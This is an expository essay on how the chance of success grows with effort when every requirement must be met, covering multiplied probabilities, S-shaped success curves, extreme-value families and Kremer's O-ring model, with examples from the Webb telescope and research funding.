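# When every problem must be solved: how the chance of success depends on effort

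## What it means for success to need every part

Some undertakings succeed only if every part works. Examples include a rocket launch and a treaty that takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it. The chance of success is found by multiplying the chances of the parts, so it can be low even when each part is likely to work. Effort may barely raise this chance at first but raise it a great deal later. Reliability engineers have used this multiplication since the Second World War to predict whether machines will work, and people who estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI now argue over whether it applies there too.

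The James Webb Space Telescope is a clear example of a project that needed every part to work. Its main mirror is 6.5 metres across, but the widest rocket nose available when engineers designed it had 4.6 metres of usable space, so the telescope had to travel folded and open itself after launch. Before the launch, NASA (2021) counted about 50 such deployments and 344 "single point failures", steps that each had to work for the mission to succeed. That was about three times the number in a landing on Mars. Some 20,000 people worked on the project over almost two decades, according to Shapiro (2022) in *The James Webb telescope had 344 ‘single point failures’ before launch*, and a failure at any of the 344 steps could have wasted that work.

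A *requirement* is a problem that people must solve for the whole undertaking to succeed. Success is *conjunctive* when it needs every requirement, so that one failure makes the whole undertaking fail. It is *disjunctive* when it needs only one of several routes to work, as when a traveller can reach a meeting by train or by car. Engineers call these arrangements series and parallel, by analogy with electrical circuits. *Assessing Product Reliability*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a series system as one that fails when its first component fails, and a parallel system as one that keeps working until its last component fails. Many real systems lie between the two, such as one that needs any three of its five pumps.

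### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose an undertaking has two requirements, with a 90% chance of meeting the first and an 80% chance of meeting the second. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 900 meet the first. How many of those also meet the second depends on whether the two requirements are related. Requirements are *independent* if learning that one was met does not change the probability that another was met. If these two are independent, about 80% of the 900 attempts, or 720, also meet the second. The chance of overall success, written S, is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

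A third independent requirement would cut the 720 by its own percentage, and so on down the list. For n independent requirements with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$,

$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n,$$

and if all of them have the same probability p, then $S = p^n$. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces this rule to the German team that built the V-1 missile, and calls the team's work "probably the first reliability model". Eric Pieruschka, in the handbook's account, put forward the version for identical parts. The general product sometimes goes by the name of Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser.

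The table gives S for a few values of p and n (own calculation).

| Chance of each requirement | 1 requirement | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.1% | 0.098% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 12.2% |
| 99% | 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The middle row is easy to check by hand. Five factors of 0.9 give 0.590, ten give 0.590 × 0.590 = 0.349, and twenty give 0.349 × 0.349 = 0.122. Ten requirements that each seem safe at 90% therefore lead to overall failure about two times in three. In the bottom row, adding up the individual chances of failure gives nearly the right answer. Ten requirements with a 1% chance of failure each add up to 10%, and the true chance of overall failure is 9.6%. Adding is much less accurate when failures are common. Ten chances of 10% add up to 100%, but the true figure is 65.1%.

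Success can be likely even with a long list of requirements, if each one is reliable enough. With 344 independent steps, S is 3.2% if each step is 99% reliable, 70.9% at 99.9%, and 96.6% at 99.99% (own calculation). Webb's engineers believed they were near the top of that range or above it. *How NASA decided Webb was ready* (Leitner and Hyde, 2022) describes how Jesse Leitner and Tupper Hyde, two NASA engineers from outside the project team, assessed the telescope's remaining risks in the year before launch. They put the risk that a failed deployment would ruin the mission in the lowest band of NASA's scale, between 0.1% and 2%. If that risk covered all 344 steps, and the steps were independent and equally reliable, then even at 2% each step could fail at most about once in 17,000 attempts. Nobody could have measured such a rate on a telescope with no predecessor, so the estimate rested on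 engineering judgement. The mission's success does not confirm the estimate, because a telescope with a 71% chance of success would probably have worked too.

S can never exceed the probability of the least likely requirement, whether or not the requirements are independent. This follows from the conjunction rule, which says that the probability of two things both happening cannot be higher than the probability of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe it as perhaps the simplest law of probability. If one requirement has a 20% chance, S is at most 20%, even with perfect work on all the others.

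### When requirements depend on each other

Independence is the first assumption that NIST lists for the series model, and it often fails. Some of the risks that Leitner and Hyde reviewed overlapped, for instance, because they all came from the same difficulty: nobody could test the whole telescope on the ground under the weightless conditions of space. A more general rule covers such cases. It uses *conditional probability*, the chance of one event given that another has happened. The probability of B given A, written $P(B \mid A)$, is the share of the cases with A that also have B:

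$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $P(A)$ gives $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$. Now let $A_1$ be the event that requirement 1 succeeds, $A_2$ the event that requirement 2 succeeds, and so on. Applying the same step again for each new requirement gives the chain rule:

$$S = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2) \times \cdots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \ldots, A_{n-1}).$$

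Each factor in the chain rule is the chance that one more requirement succeeds, given that all the earlier ones did. The rule is exact however the requirements depend on one another, and their order doesn't change the result. If the requirements are independent, the conditions make no difference, and the rule reduces to the product of their individual chances.

The conditions are easy to forget, and forgetting them can produce a badly wrong answer. Suppose a telescope has a 95% chance of a good launch, a 90% chance of unfolding properly if the launch is good, and a 98% chance of focusing properly if it has unfolded. The chain rule gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.838. But suppose an analyst asks three specialists for the overall chance that each stage succeeds, without telling them to assume that the earlier stages worked. The launch specialist answers 95%. The unfolding specialist has to allow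 for a bad launch, and answers 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. The focusing specialist has to allow for both earlier stages, and answers 83.8%, which is already the chance of overall success. Each specialist is right, but an analyst who multiplies the three answers gets 0.95 × 0.855 × 0.838 = 0.68, because the product counts the risk of a bad launch three times and the risk of bad unfolding twice (own calculation).

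Conditional probabilities also explain why confidence can rise during a mission even though the hardware has not changed. In January 2022, after the last layer of the telescope's sunshield was tightened, NASA announced that the telescope had passed about 75% of its 344 single-point failures, in a message reproduced in SPIE's *Webb*. That left roughly 86. If every step were independent and 99.99% reliable, the chance of success would have been 96.6% before the first step and 99.1% at the time of the announcement, because only the remaining steps still count (own calculation). But 75% is the share of steps completed, which equals the share of risk removed only if the steps were equally risky.

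### "All must succeed" and "any failure loses"

Two independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, have four possible outcomes. Both are met with probability 0.81, only the first with probability 0.09, only the second with probability 0.09, and neither with probability 0.01. If success needs both, the last three outcomes are failures, and their total probability is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.19, which is 1 − 0.81. Saying that success needs every requirement is therefore the same as saying that missing any one causes failure. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* defines a series system in both ways, as one that fails if any unit fails and succeeds only if all its units do. For any number of requirements, independent or not, the probability of overall failure is 1 − S.

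People judge the two wordings differently. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) recounts an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in which subjects chose which of two events to bet on. One event was drawing a red marble seven times running, with replacement, from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red, which has a probability of 0.9 to the seventh power, or 0.48. Most subjects preferred it to a more likely event, drawing a red marble in a single draw from a bag that was half red, at 0.50. Most also preferred that single draw to another more likely event, getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10% red, at 0.52.

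The 0.48 and the 0.52 add up to 1 because, if a red marble from the 10% bag counts as a breakdown, "at least one breakdown in seven" is the failure of "seven successes in a row" at 90% each. Subjects therefore overrated the chance that a seven-part project would succeed and underrated the chance that it would fail. Tversky and Kahneman explain both errors by anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single stage and adjust too little for the number of stages. They expect this habit to make planners too hopeful about new products and to make people underrate the danger of breakdown in complex systems such as nuclear reactors. The bets differed by only two percentage points, so the choices show the direction of the error but are little guide to its size.

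When success is conjunctive, failure is disjunctive, so the two terms are ambiguous unless the reader knows which outcome they describe. Writers on catastrophe often use them to describe the disaster. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model "conjunctive" if disaster needs several conditions to hold together, as in Joseph Carlsmith's six-condition account of catastrophe from AI. Disaster is then avoided if any one condition fails, so in the terms used here success is disjunctive. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* uses the labels "survival-is-conjunctive" and "survival-is-disjunctive", which avoid the ambiguity by naming the outcome.

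### Success curves and risk curves

So far each probability has been fixed, but in practice people can raise it, and therefore S, by spending more effort (work, money or time). The *success curve* is S plotted against effort, and the *risk curve* is the probability of overall failure, 1 − S, plotted the same way. The table below uses invented figures for a project with many requirements.

| Units of effort | Success, S | Gain from the last unit | Risk, 1 − S |
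|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | | 99% |
| 1 | 5% | 4 points | 95% |
| 2 | 20% | 15 points | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 30 points | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 25 points | 25% |
| 5 | 88% | 13 points | 12% |
| 6 | 94% | 6 points | 6% |

A rising curve is *convex* where each further unit of effort adds more than the last, and *concave* where it adds less. The success curve in the table is convex over the first three units, with gains of 4, 15 and 30 points, and concave after that, with gains of 25, 13 and 6. It changes from convex to concave at the turning point, where it is steepest. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on how the good that a project does varies with its funding, likewise calls diminishing returns concave and increasing returns convex. It calls projects S-shaped if their returns first increase and then decrease, and says it is doubtful that any real project has increasing returns forever. A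 success curve cannot, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

Another test, which also works for falling curves, compares the value halfway between two points on a curve with the average of the values at those points. On a convex stretch the halfway value is below the average, and on a concave stretch it is above. Between zero and two units of effort, success averages 10.5% at the ends and is 5% in the middle, so the success curve is convex there. Risk over the same stretch averages 89.5% at the ends and is 95% in the middle, so the risk curve is concave. One curve is always convex where the other is concave, because the risk curve is the success curve turned upside down. In calculus, if R = 1 − S, then the second derivative of R is minus the second derivative of S.

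The phrase "convex risk" is ambiguous. Someone who uses it may mean that returns to effort are rising, so that the next unit of work will do more good than the last. In that case the success curve is convex, but the risk curve is concave. Risk stays high through the early work and then falls fast, from 99% to 95%, to 80%, to 50%. The risk curve is convex only beyond the turning point, where it flattens out from 50% to 25%, to 12%, to 6%, and each unit of effort reduces risk by less than the one before. A funder who hears that a risk is "convex in effort" could therefore expect either more or less from the next grant than from the last one.

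## How the chance of success rises with effort

The shape of a success curve depends on how many requirements there are and on how effort raises the chance of meeting each one. The simplest case has n independent requirements, all equally hard, with the same effort x going into each, so that total effort is nx. If p(x) is the chance of meeting one requirement after x units of work on it, then

$$S(x) = p(x)^n.$$

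Few real projects put equal effort into every problem, and most stop working on a problem once they have solved it. These complications change how much effort success takes, but the chance of success rises with effort in an S-shaped curve even without them.

### A test for convexity

Suppose that one unit of work raises the chance of meeting each requirement from 50% to 60%, and a second unit raises it to 68%. The gains on each requirement shrink, from 10 points to 8. With two requirements, S rises from 25% to 36% and then to 46.2%, so the gains in S also shrink, from 11 points to 10.2. With five requirements, S rises from 3.1% to 7.8% and then to 14.5%, so the gains in S grow, from 4.7 points to 6.8 (own calculation).

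The difference arises because improving one requirement helps only if all the others succeed. With five requirements, the other four all succeed 6.3% of the time when each has a 50% chance, and 13.0% of the time when each has a 60% chance. A one-point improvement in any requirement therefore raises the overall chance of success about twice as much at 60% as at 50%, which easily outweighs the fall in the improvement from 10 points to 8. With only two requirements, the effect of a one-point improvement grows by just a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.6 points, which is not quite enough to offset that fall.

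Calculus turns this into a general test. Write p′ for the rate at which p rises with effort, and p″ for the rate at which p′ itself changes. Under diminishing returns p″ is negative. Differentiating S once gives

$$S' = n\,p^{\,n-1}\,p',$$

and differentiating again gives

$$S'' = n\,p^{\,n-2}\left[\,p\,p'' + (n-1)(p')^2\,\right].$$

The factor outside the brackets is positive whenever p is, so the success curve is convex wherever

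$$p\,p'' + (n-1)(p')^2 > 0.$$

The first term reflects the diminishing returns on each requirement. The second reflects the effect in the five-requirement example, where progress on each requirement makes progress on the others more valuable. If another identical requirement is added and the effort on each stays at x, then p, p′ and p″ don't change and only the second term grows. Adding requirements can therefore lengthen the convex part of the curve but never shorten it.

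If $p = \sqrt{x}$ for x between 0 and 1, a single requirement has diminishing returns throughout. With two requirements, the two terms balance exactly and S = x, a straight line. With three or more, the curve is convex throughout. So diminishing returns on each part do not imply diminishing returns on the whole, and having several requirements does not guarantee increasing returns.

### Chances that rise in a straight line

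Suppose searchers cover a field at a steady pace, looking for a key that is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Their chance of having found it rises linearly with effort x, so p = x/T, where T is the effort of searching the whole field. Now suppose a vault opens only with ten such keys, each lost in a different field of the same size. Since p″ is zero, only the positive term of the test remains, and S is convex until the search ends.

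Halfway through the search, S is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. It is 34.9% when nine tenths of every field has been covered, and the last tenth of the work adds the remaining 65 percentage points (own calculation). The curve steepens all the way to 100%, so stopping any earlier gives up the most productive part of the work.

### Repeated attempts with a constant chance

Searchers who cover new ground with every step do better as they go, because fewer hiding places remain. Many problems lack this feature, and each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. A person who tosses a coin until it lands heads has a 50% chance of still waiting after one toss, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. The smooth version of this pattern is

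$$p = 1 - e^{-kx},$$

where e is about 2.718 and k sets how quickly the chance of failure shrinks. With k = 1, each unit of effort removes about 63% of whatever chance of failure remains.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this pattern on language models that made many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On every problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The attempts were independent samples from an unchanging model, so the result is close to a mathematical necessity. A person who learns from failed attempts, or runs out of ideas, could show a different pattern.

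To apply the test, let $q = e^{-kx}$ be the chance that one requirement is still unmet. Then p = 1 − q, p′ = kq and p″ = −k²q, and the test expression becomes

$$-k^2 q(1-q) + (n-1)k^2q^2 = k^2 q\,(nq - 1).$$

This is positive as long as q is above 1/n. The turning point therefore comes when each requirement has a 1/n chance of failure, at an effort of x = ln(n)/k on each, where ln is the natural logarithm. Overall success at that point is

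$$S = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n,$$

which is 25% for two requirements, 32.8% for five, 34.9% for ten and 36.6% for a hundred. As n grows it approaches 1/e, about 37%. With n requirements that each have a 1/n chance of failure, one of them is unmet on average. The curve is steepest, then, when the typical project is one problem short.

The table shows ten requirements with k = 1 (own calculation, with gains worked out before rounding).

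| Total effort | Chance of each requirement | Overall success, S | Gain in S from the last 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.2% | 1.0% | 1.0 points |
| 20 | 86.5% | 23.4% | 22.3 points |
| 30 | 95.0% | 60.0% | 36.6 points |
| 40 | 98.2% | 83.1% | 23.1 points |
| 50 | 99.3% | 93.5% | 10.3 points |

The first ten units of effort produce most of the gain on each requirement, but they raise the overall chance of success, S, by only one percentage point. The third ten units add under 9 points to each requirement and almost 37 to S. Judged by S alone, the first fifth of the budget seems to achieve almost nothing, but the later gains depend on it. The turning point is at a total effort of 10 × ln(10), or about 23.

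The more requirements there are, the more effort it takes before the chance of success rises much. With a hundred requirements, the turning point comes at a total effort of about 461, twenty times as much as with ten. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance takes about 3 units of effort per requirement, whether there are ten requirements or a thousand. With ten, this rise happens between 1.6 and 4.6 units per requirement, and with a thousand, between 6.1 and 9.2 (own calculation). A project with a thousand requirements therefore needs about two thirds as much effort for a 10% chance of success as for a 90% chance.

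Radiation biologists used the same function to describe how radiation kills cells. In their multi-target model, a cell contains several sensitive targets and dies only if radiation disables all of them. *Historical view of the effects of radiation on cancer cells* traces the model to the target theory that the British physicist Douglas Lea published in the 1940s. *Mechanistic Modelling of Radiation Responses* (McMahon and Prise, 2019) gives the probability that a dose D misses a given target as $e^{-D/D_0}$, where $D_0$ is the dose that causes one hit per target on average. The chance of killing a cell with n targets is then $(1 - e^{-D/D_0})^n$. The dose corresponds to x because every target receives all of it. Under this model, small doses should kill almost no cells, and experiments on mammalian cells found weaker effects at low doses.

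The model fitted many sets of measurements, but it is no longer the standard account. McMahon and Prise describe growing evidence that in many cell lines even the smallest doses killed some cells, whereas the model predicts a completely flat start. Most researchers now use a formula with no targets in it, in which the logarithm of survival falls with the dose and with the square of the dose. Other models explain the weak effect of low doses by the cell's ability to repair itself, and researchers usually cannot tell from survival data which explanation is right. So a success curve with a flat start and a steep middle is weak evidence that success needs many separate things, because other mechanisms can produce the same shape.

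### A slow start on each requirement

Work on a hard problem may achieve little until people have understood it. The chance of meeting that one requirement then follows an S-shaped curve of its own. A common choice is the logistic function,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-m)}},$$

where m is the effort that gives a 50% chance. Its derivatives are p′ = kp(1 − p) and p″ = k²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), and the test expression simplifies to

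$$k^2p^2(1-p)\left[\,n - (n+1)p\,\right].$$

The success curve gets steeper until p reaches n/(n + 1), at an effort of m + ln(n)/k on each requirement. The chance of success at that point is (n/(n + 1))^n, which is 50% for one requirement, 40.2% for five and 38.6% for ten, and falls toward the same 37% as n grows.

The two functions share a limit because p approaches 1 in the same way in both. Once p is close to 1, the logistic chance of failure is almost exactly $e^{-k(x-m)}$, which shrinks by a constant proportion with each unit of effort, just as it does with repeated attempts. With many requirements, S stays near zero until each one is close to certain, so only the values of p near 1 matter. The slow start on each problem shifts the rise in S to the right by m units of effort per requirement and barely changes its shape.

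### Problems of unknown difficulty

Besides luck or gradual learning, p can describe our ignorance of how hard a problem is. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers one-off problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D, so that D units of resources solve it and anything less achieves nothing. The graph of success against resources is therefore a single step at D. Because nobody knows D in advance, p(x) is the probability that D is no more than x.

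Cotton-Barratt considers cases where people do not know even the order of magnitude of D. His rough criterion is that they should give no more than a 30% probability to any range from X to 10X. Someone this uncertain should have beliefs about difficulty that vary smoothly on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the effort by the same factor. He approximates those beliefs as flat between the lowest and highest plausible difficulties. Within that range, every doubling of resources adds the same amount to the chance of success, so he calls the returns logarithmic.

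If the lowest plausible difficulty is one unit and the range runs up to $e^L$ units, the chance of solving the problem is

$$p = \frac{\ln(x)}{L}.$$

Here p′ = 1/(Lx) and p″ = −1/(Lx²), so the test expression is

$$\frac{(n-1) - \ln(x)}{L^2x^2},$$

and the success curve is convex only while ln(x) is below n − 1. Suppose that there are five requirements and that the difficulty of each could lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, from 1 unit to 10,000. Then L is 9.21, and convexity ends at ln(x) = 4, which is about 55 units on each requirement. Each then has a 43% chance, and S is only 1.5% (own calculation). Nearly all of the climb takes place on the concave part of the curve.

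| Effort on each requirement | Chance of each | Overall success, S | Gain in S from this step | Gain per unit of effort on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.011 points |
| 10 to 100 | 50% | 3.1% | 3.0 points | 0.034 points |
| 100 to 1,000 | 75% | 23.7% | 20.6 points | 0.023 points |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 76.3 points | 0.008 points |

In this table (own calculation, with chances given for the end of each step), every tenfold increase in effort raises the chance of success by far more than the one before. Yet the last unit of effort adds less than one added when effort was in the hundreds, because the gain in the final step is spread over 9,000 units. The curve is convex throughout when plotted against the logarithm of effort, as in the search for the keys. Two people could disagree about whether the same project has increasing returns because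 one is thinking in multiples of effort and the other in units.

The turning point also shifts sharply with the number of requirements. With ten requirements and the same four orders of magnitude, the curve stays convex until about 8,100 units on each, where S is 79%. With eleven or more, it stays convex over the whole range (own calculation). A planner who treated five requirements and ten as much the same could misplace the turning point badly.

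The flat range is given sharp edges for convenience, and Cotton-Barratt says that the approximation is never exactly true. It fails badly when people know something definite about one end of the range. They may know that a slow, repetitive method would certainly solve the problem for 100,000 units, and be unsure only whether a quicker one exists. The chance of success then jumps to certainty at 100,000 units. If every requirement had such a method, S would also jump to certainty at that point, however low it had been just before.

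Some evidence for logarithmic returns comes from whole fields of research. Cotton-Barratt argues that each doubling of resources should bring roughly the same benefit if a field has similar numbers of problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty and the harder ones are no more valuable than the easier ones. Cotton-Barratt's essay *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015) compares this prediction with data. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns imply. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show a similar pattern, though other causes may contribute to it. For young fields, a study cited in the essay found growth closer to a square root.

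These data support the idea that difficulties spread over a wide range. They do not test the case where every problem must be solved, because each discovery in a research field has value of its own and the benefits add up. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers share their effort equally among those still unsolved. They have solved 58 problems after 1,000 units of effort and 81 after 2,000. Solving 81 gives them 81% of the total benefit if the benefits add up, but if success needs all 100 solutions, they gain nothing until they have put in about 2,610 units (own calculation; the essay's figure of 2,484 for the total difficulty leaves out the hardest problem).

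### Heavy-tailed difficulty

A flat range has a highest plausible difficulty, and sometimes there is no good reason to choose one. Cotton-Barratt also considers a person who has no idea at all of the scale of a problem. Such a person, he argues, should use a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the problem is still unsolved falls as a power of the effort spent:

$$p = 1 - x^{-a}, \qquad x \ge 1.$$

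The exponent a determines how heavy the tail is, meaning how much probability remains on very large difficulties. With a = 1, doubling the effort halves the chance of failure. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen argued for the same distribution in a working paper on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they applied it to the time until people have a clear idea of how far away AGI is.

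Fifty failures on a problem of unknown difficulty suggest that the problem is hard, whereas fifty tails in a row don't change a coin's chance of landing heads on the next toss. Under the Pareto distribution, the chance that the next unit of effort brings success is about a/z after z units have failed, so it is a tenth as high after 1,000 units as after 100.

In the language-model experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues found that failure fell exponentially on each problem but only as a power law when averaged over all 128, because a small number of very hard problems remained unsolved long after the rest. They proved that this happens when the chances of success on a single attempt have a particular kind of spread near zero. In the simplest example, a problem's chance of success per attempt, u, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that k attempts all fail is then the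 average of $(1-u)^k$ over all values of u, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave a 10% chance of failure and 99 leave a 1% chance, which is nearly the Pareto curve with a = 1. Someone who does not know which kind of problem they face should therefore use the averaged curve, even if each problem would follow the exponential one. For several requirements, the product formula also assumes that their difficulties are unrelated.

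With q now standing for $x^{-a}$, the chance that a requirement is still unmet, the test gives a convex curve while

$$q > \frac{a+1}{na+1}.$$

For large n, the average number of unmet requirements at the turning point, nq, approaches (a + 1)/a, and S approaches $e^{-(a+1)/a}$. With a = 1, an average of two requirements are unmet at that point, and S is about 13.5%. S falls to 5.0% with a heavier tail (a = 0.5) and rises to 22.3% with a lighter one (a = 2). As a becomes very large, S at the turning point returns to 37%.

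The long tail also means that the last gains in the chance of success take much more effort. With ten requirements and a = 1, a 50% chance of success takes about 15 units of effort on each requirement, a 90% chance takes 95 and a 99% chance takes 995. With repeated attempts and k = 1, the figures are 2.7, 4.6 and 6.9 (own calculation). The choice of units affects these numbers but not their ratios. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the effort by about ten with the long tail and by about one and a half with repeated attempts.

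### The hardest problem determines the curve

Let D be the effort that a requirement turns out to take, whether because of its difficulty or bad luck. After x units of effort on each requirement, the project succeeds if every D is at most x. The chance of overall success is therefore the probability that the largest D is at most x.

The curve starts flat because early effort solves the easy problems, but the hardest problem on a long list is very unlikely to be easy. The slope of the curve at x measures how likely the hardest problem is to take almost exactly x effort, so the turning point, where the curve is steepest, is the most likely difficulty of the hardest problem.

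Statisticians studied such maximums long before anyone applied them to projects, because engineers who build flood defences care about the largest flood in a century, not the average one. Their extreme-value theory describes the largest of n independent values from the same distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable form as n grows, it must belong to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. Which family it belongs to depends only on the upper tail of the original distribution.

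Repeated attempts lead to the Gumbel family. Writing the effort on each requirement as x = (ln(n) + z)/k, so that z = 0 is the turning point, makes the chance of failure on each one $e^{-z}/n$. Then

$$S = \left(1 - \frac{e^{-z}}{n}\right)^n \;\to\; e^{-e^{-z}},$$

which is the Gumbel distribution. At z = 0 it equals 1/e, so the 37% belongs to the whole family and is not a peculiarity of one formula. The logistic function leads to the same limit. Heavy-tailed difficulty leads to the Fréchet family instead. Writing $x = n^{1/a}z$ makes S approach $e^{-z^{-a}}$, which is steepest at the height of $e^{-(a+1)/a}$ found above. When difficulty has a firm upper limit that it approaches without thinning out, as in the search for keys or the flat logarithmic range, the limit belongs to the Weibull family, and for large n the curve is steepest at the very end.

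The family also determines how much harder the hardest problem becomes as requirements are added. It becomes somewhat harder if the distribution is thin-tailed, but a heavy-tailed distribution keeps producing problems far harder than the earlier ones. With repeated attempts and k = 1, there is an even chance that the hardest of ten problems takes no more than 2.7 units, and the hardest of a hundred no more than 5.0. In the heavy-tailed case with a = 1, the corresponding figures are 15 and 145 units (own calculation).

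### What changes with the function

The table compares the value of S at the turning point (own calculation).

| How the chance of each requirement rises | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated attempts | 32.8% | 34.9% | 37% |
| Logistic | 40.2% | 38.6% | 37% |
| Difficulty spread evenly over four orders of magnitude | 1.5% | 79% | 100% |
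| Heavy-tailed, a = 1 | 13.2% | 13.4% | 13.5% |

In all five cases, S stays close to zero through the early effort, even when each requirement makes its fastest progress then. This depends on where the project starts. If ten requirements each have a 95% chance of success with no work, S starts at 59.9%, and with repeated attempts the project is already past its turning point, so each unit of effort adds less than the one before. For any function, with the same effort on each requirement, having more requirements lowers S and cannot shorten the convex stretch.

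The 37% figure is much less secure, even within the Gumbel family. Cotton-Barratt asks how his results would change if difficulty followed a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, instead of a flat range. The log-normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, so its turning point must eventually approach 37% as the number of requirements grows. But if one standard deviation is a factor of ten in difficulty, the turning point is at about 11% for ten requirements and 17% for a hundred (own calculation). The limit is therefore of little use for any list of problems that a person could write down.

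The level at which the curve flattens can change too. Under every function here, enough effort can solve any problem, but Cotton-Barratt points out that some problems may be impossible. If each of ten requirements has an independent 5% chance of being impossible, S can never exceed 59.9%, however much effort is made. If the possible requirements are solved by repeated attempts, the turning point would still come at the same effort, but the success rate there would be 20.9% instead of 34.9% (own calculation).

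A group that has ten requirements and estimates its chance of success at 20% therefore can't tell from that estimate alone whether the next unit of effort will raise the chance more than the last one did. It will if repeated attempts solve the group's problems at a constant rate, because the chance of success has not yet reached its fastest rise. If the problems' difficulty is heavy-tailed with a = 1, the fastest rise has already passed, and most of the remaining risk comes from one or two problems that may be far harder than the rest.

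## What extra effort is worth and where to put it

The value of one more unit of effort depends on how much work other people do. In the project with ten requirements, each solved by repeated attempts, the first ten units of effort bring the chance of success to 1.0% and the next ten bring it to 23.4%. If two people give ten units each, spread evenly over the requirements, losing either one would lower the chance by 22.3 percentage points. Crediting each person with 22.3 points gives a total of about 45, although together they achieved only 23.4. Past the turning point, the credits add up to less than the joint result. Five such people reach a 93.5% chance, but losing any one of them would lower it by only 10.3 points, so their credits total about 52 (own calculation).

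### Kremer's O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model of work in which one mistake can ruin the product. The title refers to the seals that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. A firm in the model carries out n tasks, and its expected output is

$$E(y) = k^{\alpha}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right) nB.$$

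Here k is the firm's capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Worker i's skill, $q_i$, is the average share of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. A skill of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value. Firms in the model cannot make up for low skill by hiring more workers, such as two mediocre chefs in place of one good one.

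Because the skills multiply, a better worker adds more to output when the other workers are good too. Firms with skilled staff therefore bid the most for skilled recruits, and workers of similar skill end up together. Suppose there are four workers, two with a skill of 0.9 and two with 0.5, and each product takes two tasks. Pairing workers of equal skill gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 good products on average, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 (own calculation). For any two skills a and b, the advantage of sorting is a² + b² − 2ab, which equals (a − b)² and is never negative.

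Small differences in skill can also produce large differences in output. With ten tasks and no capital, workers who are 10% more skilled produce 2.6 times as much (own calculation). Kremer suggests this helps explain why incomes differ so much between countries. He cites a study of early twentieth-century textile mills in which one New England worker did as much as nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China. With ten tasks, a 20% difference in skill is enough to produce a sixfold gap. The model also fits the fact that secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks. Kremer accepts that each of these patterns may have other causes, so they are only suggestive evidence for the model.

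The benefit of having good colleagues keeps growing past the turning point. Suppose a specialist works on one of the ten requirements while others work on the remaining nine. When each of those nine has had two units of effort, a one-point improvement in the specialist's requirement adds 0.27 points to the overall chance of success. It adds 0.63 points after three units on each, and 0.85 after four (own calculation). The success curve still flattens, because each new unit of effort adds fewer points to its own requirement.

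The order of the stages also matters when people can check the work between them. Order doesn't change the chance of overall success, but a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. In this version of the model, the most skilled workers take the last stages, much as Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. Suppose two stages take 100 hours each and have success chances of 60% and 90%. An attempt takes 160 hours on average if the riskier stage comes first, because 40% of attempts end there, and 190 hours if it comes second (own calculation).

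When each person's effort is worth more if others contribute, a group can get stuck at a low level of effort. Kremer finds that if employers cannot observe skill perfectly, people have more reason to train when others do, so a country can settle at either a high or a low level of skill. The same can happen in the ten-requirement project. Suppose four people could each give ten units, and each would do so for a gain of at least 15 points. A person who expects nobody else to help would add only one point and so stays out, while a person who expects the other three to help would add 23 points and so joins. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so the same four people could end up with no chance of success or an 83.1% chance (own calculation).

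### One budget and two possible futures

People often have to prepare before they know which situation they will face. Suppose a charity wants a new law, and two parties are equally likely to win the next election. The charity would need a different campaign for each party, each with its own ten requirements, and work on one campaign is useless if the other party wins. The charity can put its whole budget into one campaign or split it equally between the two. The table shows its chance of success (own calculation).

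| Total effort | All on one scenario | Half on each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 11.7% | 1.0% |
| 40 units | 41.6% | 23.4% |
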